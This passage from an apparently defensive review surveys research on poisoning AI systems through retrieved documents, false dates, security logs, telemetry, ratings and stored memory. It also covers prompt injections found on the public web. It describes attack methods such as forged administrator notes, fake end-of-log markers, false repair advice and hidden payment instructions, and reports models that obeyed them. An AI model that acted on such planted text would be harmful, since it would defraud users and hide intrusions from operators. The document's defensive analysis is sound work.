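All these studies assume that the attacker can already get text into the corpus. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add several texts per question but cannot read the corpus or query the model. They suggest that an attacker could add texts by editing Wikipedia, publishing false news, hosting a website, or being an insider at the company. Chang and colleagues consider public sources such as Wikipedia, and did not test private corpora or corpora with strict checks on new material. In the ToxicRAG study, the attacker can add one document per question but cannot alter or delete existing ones. Lu and colleagues leave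 open whether any real system allows this. *DenialRAG* (2026), which describes another one-document attack, lists company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as ways into a private corpus. The purchasing assistant reads from at least two of these.

### The advantage of looking new

The one-passage attacks increasingly claim to offer newer information. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one that labels the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. AuthChain adds a recent date. ToxicRAG presents the old answer as formerly correct, then describes an invented event that changed it, and Zhao and colleagues' attack works similarly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to accept a flat contradiction than an apparent update. Their results partly support this. Their attack did best on two of the three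 question sets, but on MS-MARCO the 2025 attack beat it by 60% to 40%.

A false update injected into live data attracts little attention because it looks like a genuine one. Prices change, policies expire, and suppliers switch banks.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone can move a passage up a model's ranking. They had seven models, all now old, rerank retrieved passages: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B).

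For each of 129 search queries, a model first ranked 100 passages without added dates. Fang and colleagues then put an artificial publication date in front of each passage and had the model rank the list again. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for the passage in first place. They measured how much newer the top K passages became:

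YS(K) = (1/K) × Σ (year at rank i after reranking − year at rank i before), summed over the top K ranks

With K set to 10, the average shift ranged from 0.82 years for Qwen2.5-72B to 4.78 years for Llama 3 8B. Individual passages moved by up to 95 ranks, and even in the steadiest case one passage moved by 61 ranks. Larger models were generally more stable, but every model shifted towards newer dates.

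The shift of 4.78 years is small, since ranking by date alone would have reversed the list and made the top ten 90 years newer. The experiment's design also had a weakness, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates and any reshuffling would make them newer. Fang and colleagues don't report having the models rank the list a second time without dates, so some of the shift may be ordinary instability in the models' rankings.

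In their second experiment, they gave four of the open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, and recorded which one each model preferred. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025. The preference reversed in 25.2% of pairs on average for Llama 3 8B, 21.0% for Llama 3 70B, 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. This test also had no control with neutral dates, but instability alone seems unlikely to explain reversals in up to a quarter of pairs.

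A false date is easy to produce. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor, yet even a corrected typo can reset the "last updated" line, and website owners already use this to climb search rankings. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, points out that a preference for recent text can arise both when the system ranks passages and when the model reasons over them.

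### What newer models do with dates

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested the later step, in which the model writes the answer, and included models from 2026. Each model received two versions of a Wikipedia page, an older one with, say, an athlete's former team and a newer one with the current team. Each version carried the time of its last edit and a collection date, the day someone fetched the copy. Only the edit time shows which version is newer, because fetching an old page today doesn't update it.

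The question was about a particular day. Oh and colleagues labeled one version as collected that day and the other as collected the day after, then swapped the two dates. The swap changed nothing relevant to the answer, and they compared both arrangements so that they would not mistake ordinary instability for an effect.

On 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the older version had the date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a further test on 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points even with an instruction to ignore collection dates. Swapping dates that were months away from the day in question had little effect, so the models tended to choose the copy dated close to that day rather than simply the latest one. For a question about today, the copy with the closest date is usually the one that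 arrived most recently.

The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points on the same 128 pages, too little to distinguish from no effect. Reasoning before answering may partly explain this, since it cut Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model, lost 51.8 points even with reasoning.

This is good news about irrelevant dates, but it doesn't show how the newest models handle false ones. Oh and colleagues changed the collection dates but never the edit times. If an attacker forges the edit time, a model that reads dates correctly is likely to pick the forged version. Better reasoning about dates could make such an attack more reliable, though they did not test this.

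### Why the preference has to stay

Systems read live data so that new information can replace old. An operator who hid all dates from the model, or told it to give new text no extra weight, would work against that purpose. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned many correct answers, so models can also err by trusting old text too much. The models they tested followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, which is what an operator wants after a recall or a change of policy.

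Ahmed and colleagues also tested a reranker that uses dates. With accurate dates, it reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates, the gain was small, and wrong dates could push outdated documents higher in the ranking.

Telling models when a document stopped applying helped them reject outdated guidance much more than giving its date did. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document and changed only the day on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. With dates alone, the models adjusted their answers only modestly. Once they were told when the old guidance had ended, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format.

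For the purchasing assistant, this suggests storing an end date with each policy and notice. But the end dates need the same protection as the documents, because if a sentence in a supplier's notice can cancel earlier notices, an attacker can cancel them by writing that sentence.

### One false notice against three correct ones

Suppose a pump manufacturer has sent three notices over the past two years, each giving the same bank account for payments. This morning, an attacker who has taken over the manufacturer's account on the supplier feed sends a fourth notice, dated today, that mentions a change of bank and gives a different bank account. A buyer then asks the assistant where to pay an invoice.

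The retriever returns the five passages that score highest against the question. Suppose the three correct notices score 0.95, 0.91 and 0.90, and the next-best genuine passages, about delivery terms and spare parts, score 0.74 and 0.70. The false notice only has to score above 0.70 to be returned. Any notice about this supplier's bank details would probably score that high, and the attacker doesn't need to imitate the buyer's wording. The model then receives all four notices, three correct and one false.

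In tests by Chang and colleagues, a plain false document placed alongside three correct ones succeeded in 2.5–17% of cases. A false document with an endorsement and a recent date succeeded in 43–47%. In their main experiment, the retriever found the planted document for 91–98% of the questions. Multiplying the two ranges gives a rough overall success rate of about 39–46% for the more convincing version. These results come from older models answering questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. A model is unlikely to know this account number, so the real risk may be higher.

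A reranker could make matters worse. If it keeps only two passages and the false notice is one of them because of its date, the false notice competes with only one correct notice. In one-against-one cases, the more convincing document succeeded 55–72% of the time. Retrieving more passages would keep the correct notices, but the false one would remain among them.

The false notice also carries an accurate date, since it did arrive today, so checking that date against the feed's log would reveal nothing. If the manufacturer had in fact changed banks, the assistant would see the same pattern, with three older notices giving one account and a new one giving another. A rule that follows the majority would reject the false notice, but after a genuine change it would keep sending money to the closed account. If the assistant followed the newest notice instead, it would accept false and genuine changes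 alike. Defences that compare documents can reveal the conflict, but the four notices don't contain enough information to determine which account is right.

When notices give different bank details for a supplier, the assistant should report that they disagree, show when each one arrived, and leave the payment on hold until someone has phoned the supplier's staff, who can confirm which details are correct. The buyer should use a number already on file, because any number in the new notice may be the attacker's.

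## Attacks through logs, telemetry, ratings and stored memory

A false supplier notice has no effect until a buyer asks about that supplier. But some systems read new data all day without anyone asking a question, for instance to monitor a company's servers or update a ranking of suppliers. An attacker doesn't have to guess what users will ask such a system, because it reads the attacker's text or numbers as part of its routine work.

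### Instructions inside security logs

A security log records what happens on a company's servers, including what intruders do. Many of its fields contain text that the intruder chose, such as the user name in a failed login or the address of a requested page. Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, so some now have a language model read the logs. An intruder who probes a website for weaknesses can include a message to the model in the same request, and the company's software will record it in the log that the model reads.

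Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested injection through logs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They generated artificial log entries and asked the model to label an entry as malicious or harmless, summarise it, or recommend a response. They tested every combination of these three tasks, four kinds of injection and four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition had 120 malicious entries with an injection and 80 harmless entries without one.

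The best-known injection, an order to ignore previous instructions, never made the model label a malicious entry as harmless. Text disguised as encoded data had no effect on any task. When entries included a forged note from a security administrator declaring them safe, the undefended model labelled 68% of malicious entries as harmless. Another injection imitated the structure of the input by adding a fake end-of-log marker and then a harmless verdict. It corrupted 96% of undefended summaries but only 17% of labels.

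Pandey and Bhujang attribute the weakness of summaries to the model's freedom to decide which evidence matters, what to omit and how to express doubt. Their scoring probably widened the gap between summaries and labels, since a summary counted as corrupted if it merely left out the attack or played it down, while a label had to be plainly wrong. But none of the model's summaries failed when the injection was the disguised text, so it could summarise these attacks properly. They also found that almost no summaries called the entry harmless outright, so a program that searched for such a verdict would miss most corrupted summaries.

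Every defence used tags around each log field and a warning to the model that the contents were data, not instructions. One added a filter for typical injection phrases, and another restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows the success rate of whichever injection worked best.

| Task | No defence | Tags and warning | Tags, warning and filter | Tags, warning and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
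| Labelling | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarising | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang's main result is that fixed answers reduced the average success rate of injections from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes injections that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. An attacker who picks the best injection for the task still succeeds 20–38% of the time against fixed answers. In labelling, injections that forged authority succeeded more often with fixed answers (33%) than with tags alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang did not test the filter and fixed answers together.

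Newer models resist better, at least when the attacker wants them to run a command. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as debugging agents that read cloud logs and could act on what they found. Most of the 32 planted texts were disguised as documented fixes, and Shah tried each one five times per model. Of the three oldest models, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and GPT-4o in 52.5%. The other five ranged from 33.1% for Qwen3 Coder Next down to 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When told to report findings without carrying out fixes, every model except Llama ran the command in less than 2% of trials, while Llama still did so in 30%.

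The logs still influenced Sonnet despite its 0% rate. It ran a dangerous command other than the planted one in 19.4% of trials, compared with none of the 50 trials with harmless logs. Opus ran a dangerous command, planted or not, in 15.6% of trials, but the rate was similar with harmless logs (18%), so that total is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Shah did not test summaries, so it is unclear how far newer models have overcome the weakness that was greatest in GPT-4o-mini.

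Filters have trouble detecting attack text formatted as log entries. Microsoft's filter flagged one of Shah's 32 texts and Google's flagged none, although both caught the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen each log entry. This raised detection from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless entries, but increased the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Most of their test attacks came from general collections of harmful requests, which are probably easier to detect than a fake repair note. They also limited the system to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, and had an ordinary program check the details before anything ran. This prevents a successful injection from running the attacker's own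 commands, though it can still make the system block the wrong address.

### False readings in telemetry

Telemetry is data that software sends about its own operation, such as error counts, response times and reports that a step succeeded or failed. A false value can mislead a model even when the telemetry contains no instructions.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) measured this effect on agents that analyse data. Their software let an agent's tool run correctly, then changed the result before the agent received it, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. On 118 tasks, a GPT model in three agent frameworks succeeded 92–99% of the time with correct results and 59–67% of the time with changed ones. The true effect is larger, because the change reached the agent in only 74–86% of runs. A second attempt helped if only the first result was false. If later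 results could be false too, some agents checked their answer, received bad data again and kept the wrong conclusion.

An attacker who submits false telemetry can affect every user of a system. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that recommends software libraries partly by how often each one has worked. An attacker submits reports that look normal individually but falsely show a sound encryption library failing and a malicious one working well, and the assistant begins to recommend the malicious one.

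Three proposed defenses are still untested. The first compares the events that client programs sent with the events that the analytics service received, since a mismatch points to loss or tampering in transit. The second checks whether one customer or access key dominates a statistic, for instance by supplying 90% of a library's failures. The third audits changes to the counting rules, because an attacker who can redefine an error as a success doesn't need to forge any reports. Comparing events won't detect false reports from a client that the attacker runs, because the sent and received events will match.

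*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) demonstrates a complete attack on agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. The attack software sent a web application requests for nonexistent pages and users. Each request contained a false explanation for the resulting errors and a "fix" that would weaken security, such as returning to an old version with known flaws. The application copied this text into its logs. More than 100 errors in a minute then set off the alert that started the agent's investigation.

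Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes, with five runs of each combination (180 in all). The agents recommended the attacker's fix in about 90% of runs (84% with GPT-4.1 and 96% with GPT-4o). Ten ordinary prompt injections, which used commands instead of a false diagnosis, all failed when delivered the same way in the setup that was easiest to attack, and the agent recognised more than half of them as malicious. Both models are now old, and the rate would probably be lower today, since the newer models in Shah's test mostly refused to carry out similar fake fixes.

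Some agents made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up real details, such as the exact version of the server software, and adding them to their reports. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct.

To block the attack, Pasquini and colleagues sent a unique marker word through every input of each application before deployment and recorded where it appeared in the telemetry. A program then replaced the text in those places with neutral labels such as "User#12" before the agent read it. When they repeated the attacks, none succeeded. The method depends on finding every such place in advance. It suits fault diagnosis better than security analysis, where the intruder's text is often the evidence. It also doesn't block false numbers, so an attacker could still set off the alert with a flood of errors.

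### Bought ratings and inflated counts

Ratings are open to the same kind of manipulation, and often anyone with an account can submit them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that learns from users' ratings which flight sellers to prefer. An attacker's bots give the assistant five stars whenever it chooses an overpriced fraudulent seller and one star whenever it chooses an honest one. To detect this, the researchers suggest recording how reliably each rater's identity has been established and how quickly each rater submits ratings. Operators can then look for sudden shifts, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one option from a single region, and for ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, which suggest a script.

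Suppose the purchasing assistant ranks suppliers by delivery reports that many companies submit to a shared trade platform. One supplier has 190 on-time deliveries out of 200 (95%). A rival then submits 60 false reports of late deliveries, which lowers the on-time rate to 190/260 (73%). If all 60 come from one account, that account supplies 60 of the 70 late reports (86%), so a check for dominant sources would catch it. If the rival spreads them evenly over 30 accounts, each supplies only 3% of the late reports and the check would miss them. A burst detector would still flag 60 reports in an hour, but probably not two a day for a month. The remaining clue would be the unexplained rise in the supplier's late deliveries from 5% to 27%, but a real decline in service could look the same.

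Download counts can be very easy to inflate. ClawHub is a public directory of "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that skills with more downloads appear higher in ClawHub's search results. A researcher named O'Reilly told The Stack that he had pushed the download count of his own skill, which contained a harmless demonstration of a backdoor, above 4,000. The site neither limited the rate of downloads nor checked whether the same person was downloading repeatedly.

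Popularity claims also influence models that choose products. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two equivalent products and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that thousands of customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences each led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest sentence, a seller could therefore charge over $21 more for a $100 product and still be chosen half the time.

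If a provider trains its model on user ratings, malicious ratings can alter the model's weights, and deleting those ratings afterwards would not undo the training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who asks a chatbot to pick at random between a true and a false statement, then votes for the false one whenever it comes up. After training on a few hundred such votes, a small open model repeated the falsehood in other contexts, while its general test scores barely changed. The attacker's votes made up 10% of the training data in the main experiments, far more than one user would normally contribute to a large service.

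### From one page to later sessions

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which one web page misled a travel assistant long after the visit, through a note in the assistant's memory. The steps were as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a page that looks like emergency travel advice and hides extra text in it.
2. The assistant's browser tool fetches the page, and a separate program extracts all its text, including the hidden part.
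3. The assistant saves the hidden claim as a useful fact.
4. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant retrieves the note and recommends the attacker's fake booking service.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about their users.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an attack succeeds at each step. They connected GPT-5.6 Luna to five memory systems in turn and gave it series of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. In the first session, they added one malicious text to a tool's result, and the attacker did nothing after that. For each later task, they recorded whether the assistant retrieved the text and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

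The overall rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the assistant acts on what it retrieves, as in the Cornell test of research agents. With A-MEM, which stores linked notes, the assistant retrieved the attack text in 90% of later tasks and acted on it in 23% of those, so the attack affected 21% of later tasks. The last column of the table shows results for texts that another model rewrote over several rounds to suit each memory system.

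| Memory system | Stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Acted on it, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

The differences come largely from how the systems handle text. Mem0 extracts short facts from each session, which often removed the malicious text. Graphiti stored the malicious text almost every time but usually returned only brief statements about how things are related, which often omitted it. Neither design reliably blocked the text, since rewriting it raised Mem0's storage rate from 61% to 77%.

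A security test that ends with the first session can miss the attack. The assistant using Graphiti obeyed the rewritten text immediately in 4% of runs and at least once later in 30%. For the assistant using A-MEM, the figures were 19% and 71%.

In longer series of up to 60 tasks, the effect weakened over time for four of the systems. With Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the model's input, about 15% of tasks still went wrong more than 30 sessions later. The effect was much smaller if the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, because the malicious text had to compete with them: the share of later tasks affected was 0% for Letta and at most 5% for the others. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of these runs. A newly installed assistant with an empty memory is probably the most exposed.

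Malicious notes can also multiply, because an assistant that has acted on one may save a new note about what it did. With the rewritten text, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious content retrieved one of these new notes, so deleting only the original may not end the attack.

### Checking what goes into memory

The obvious time to stop this attack is when the assistant saves a note. Forcepoint recommends giving each proposed note a risk score, then rejecting or quarantining risky notes, marking them as untrusted or asking the user to confirm them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose logging every write with its author and a hash (a short code that changes if the content changes), and letting only privileged processes write to sensitive parts of the memory. They also propose recording which notes contributed to each answer, so that a note behind several bad answers is easy to spot.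 They suggest similar checks for newly ingested documents.

There is little evidence so far on how well such checks work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover memory attacks. It also found that letting an agent save and retrieve notes freely helps it with long tasks but makes it easier to attack. *Hidden in Memory* tested protective instructions in the prompt and got inconsistent results across models. Removing duplicates would stop at least one published attack, which works only if the assistant stores the same text hundreds of times (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026). Removing duplicates would not stop the attacks in MemoryDojo, which needed only one exposure.

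The purchasing assistant could follow a rule that limits which notes each source can create. Only a buyer's own message could create a note about that buyer's preferences, and no conversation could create a note about bank details. Notes drawn from websites and supplier notices would carry their source and an expiry date. A supplier's email pasted in by a buyer would still get around the rule, so the assistant should show the buyer each new note about preferences before saving it.

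### How long the effect lasts and who would notice

| Way in | How long the effect lasts | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Security logs | One analysis, or longer if the model reads the same entries again | An analyst who opens the original entry |
| Telemetry and ratings | Until the false records drop out of the statistic, or until retraining if the model learned from them | Staff who monitor the statistic, or a supplier that loses orders |
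| Stored memory | Until someone deletes the note and its copies | The user, by reading the saved notes or questioning the advice |

Of these attacks, log injection has the briefest direct effect, but its consequences may last longer. If it causes a summary to omit an intrusion, the intruder can stay in the network long after the summary is out of use. The original log entry still records what happened, but an analyst who relies on the summary has no reason to open it.

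How long false ratings affect a score depends on how the operator calculates it. Suppose the supplier in the delivery-report example receives 100 genuine reports a month, 95 of them for on-time deliveries. An average over all reports would take nine months to get back above 90%. An average over the last 90 days would drop the false reports after about three months, but until then they would carry more weight than in the all-time average. Individual buyers would see nothing odd, because the assistant would recommend another plausible supplier.

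An attack through stored memory can affect an assistant's answers for a long time, and few people see the effects. The page that planted the text may have disappeared, and if the notes belong to one user, colleagues who ask the same question get a normal answer. A complaint that the assistant gives one buyer different advice from everyone else is therefore a good reason to check that buyer's notes.

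## How often live web sources have been manipulated

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers planted the hostile text themselves, usually in a test system. Operators also need to know how often other people plant such text on the public web and how often it works. Field evidence exists for hidden instructions on web pages and for false news that chatbots pick up when they search.

### Hidden instructions on public pages

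Google researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for text addressed to AI systems. They looked for typical injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the early matches were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection quote the same phrases.

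Many of the real injections were pranks, such as instructions to change tone. Others were instructions for AI systems to add a note to their summaries, recommend the site owner's business or stay away from the site. One directed AI systems to a page of text that never finishes loading. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but Google judged these crude and found little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

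Google published no counts, so the 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. If the counts were as low as 25 and 33, chance could easily explain the difference. Even a large rise might be the work of a few people, since a site owner can change thousands of pages by adding one line to a template. The figure is a reason for continued monitoring, but operators can't use it to estimate how likely a system is to encounter an injection.

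### The missing base rate

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, supply the number that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases. After manual checks they rejected more than half of the 27,860 matches. The rest were on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts (roughly, websites), out of 24.8 million hosts:

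9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

285 / 24.8 million ≈ 11 hosts per million

If the purchasing assistant read 1,000 randomly chosen web pages a day, it would come across an injected page about once every four months. But a search doesn't choose pages at random, and an attacker who writes a page to rank well for buyers' questions could reach the assistant much sooner. The count is also a lower bound, because it leaves out most pages behind a login, text in images, most wording in other languages, and pages that a site shows only to AI systems.

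Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by purpose. Some served more than one purpose, and 2,632 had no clear purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the output with junk | 8,469 | 6,987 | 1,840 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
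| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Make the system run a command | 157 | 141 | 24 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The promotional group matters most to a purchasing department and makes up about a tenth of the total. Theft of secrets gets much more attention but accounts for fewer than one in a thousand.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and other posts by users. This count may understate manipulation of forums, because the archive leaves out most social media and the search looked only for command phrases. The search would have missed the forum edits that Zhang and colleagues emulated at Cornell, which only recommended an invented product.

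How long injections stay up is less certain. Of the affected pages with an older archived copy, 93% already had their injection three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections are durable, but their sample leaves out pages whose owners had already removed one. When they revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in HTML elements were gone, though many of those may have been on short-lived pages such as job listings.

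In one test, thirteen models summarised pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones.

Models also obeyed hidden text more often when they received plain text (3.9% of runs) than when they received the page's HTML code (1.1%), which shows that the text was hidden. Part of that gap is an artefact, because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. However, models also obeyed in 1.1% of runs with a shorter format that kept the page's structure, and few of those runs failed, so the structure probably does help. Many ingestion programs strip pages down to plain text, which removes the evidence that a sentence was hidden from human readers. None of these models had tools, so the test doesn't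 show how often an agent would go on to act.

### What the security companies found

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten live web pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for trigger phrases. Two were meant to get money, one by giving an agent the steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal and the other by directing it to a donation link. Another page contained a command to delete files, and another contained a request for a secret key.

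Several of the ten look like jokes or protests against scraping. One is a request for a poem about corn, one is an instruction to repeat the word "cows", and one is in a code comment labelled "AI funnies". The page with the request for a key also has an instruction to the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so the page may be part of a game. Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but names no victim and doesn't report trying them on a model.

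Sewani also argues that similar wording on different sites points to organised tooling. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, but reuse can also come from people copying jokes from one another. One template, which tells the model to send its user to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times on a single host, so counting injections instead of sites can make one owner's habit look like a trend.

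*Fooling AI Agents*, a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a more determined attempt. A scam page selling "military" glasses contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. *Fooling AI Agents* calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review in a heading, but states in the text below that the team knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer.

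For *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler tested live attack pages on an AI agent. The first campaign used a fake documentation site for a Python library, filled with keywords to rank well in searches for that library. The attackers used hidden text and metadata to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and to give them a way to pay. Zscaler connected the site to ten code repositories that promoted similar sites.

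Zscaler gave its agent a browser and a payment tool, in a sandbox with no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four are now old, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly in Shah's test with planted log entries. The four are 15% of the models tested, but the attack success rate is unknown because Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model. Zscaler also deliberately set no spending limit, but a limit might not have helped much. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to stay within agents' usual limits.

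The second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to rank the imitation first. When Zscaler included the official site among the pages, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. A buyer's assistant with a checked list of suppliers' web addresses would have the same advantage as the models given the official site.

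Zscaler's report does not show that any agent outside the sandbox paid anyone. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and the site also tried to charge human visitors. Zscaler nevertheless wrote that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, goes further and states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases should check the original reports.

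Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all sell protection against these attacks and mention their products in their reports. The pages they found are real, so this commercial interest probably affects how they label the pages more than the facts they report. For example, a Forcepoint marketing page calls Sewani's ten examples "working attacks". Khodayari and colleagues, who had no product to promote, found mostly junk and protest. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because a company whose agent wrongly paid $3 might never notice.

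### False news in chatbots that search

The best-studied case of false news is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few readers, and one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month.

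In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and has a commercial interest in such findings, since AI companies can license its data on false claims. Later studies gave very different figures.

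| Study | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims spread by the Pravda network, each in three wordings | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% repeated, 18% no answer, 48% debunked |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in that month's news | The same | 35% repeated, 0% no answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on pro-Kremlin claims | Confirming the claim | 5% confirmed |
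| NPR with NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions on claims pushed by China, Iran and Russia | Failing to challenge the claim in any way | About three quarters debunked |

### How the wording affects the result

NewsGuard asked the chatbots about each of its 15 claims in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally whether the claim was true, a "leading" prompt assumed it was, and a "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim.

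A third of the prompts (150) were malign. NewsGuard didn't publish results by wording, and with 151 failures in total, the failure rate on the other 300 prompts could be almost anything up to 50%. The examples show that chatbots did fail on some of those 300. Four of the ten chatbots said that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and six accepted the false premise of a question about why Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network. But the headline figure of 33% combines results for users who want the truth and users who want propaganda, so an operator whose users mainly want the truth can't use it to estimate its own risk.

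### What happened when refusals fell to zero

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of false answers from chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

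Part of the rise follows simply from answering more questions. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions, so the share of false answers among those was

18 / (100 − 31) = 26%

If the systems had answered every question in 2024 and made errors at the same rate as on the questions they did answer, that year's figure would have been 26%. Declining fewer questions therefore accounts for 8 of the 17 extra percentage points, assuming that the questions they declined were no harder than the rest. Correct debunks also rose, from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025.

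The remaining 9 points may not reflect a trend, because NewsGuard picks new claims every month and the results vary widely. NewsGuard (2025) counted 28% false answers in June, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20% for July. The rate then rose 15 points to 35% in August, nearly as much as it rose over the whole year.

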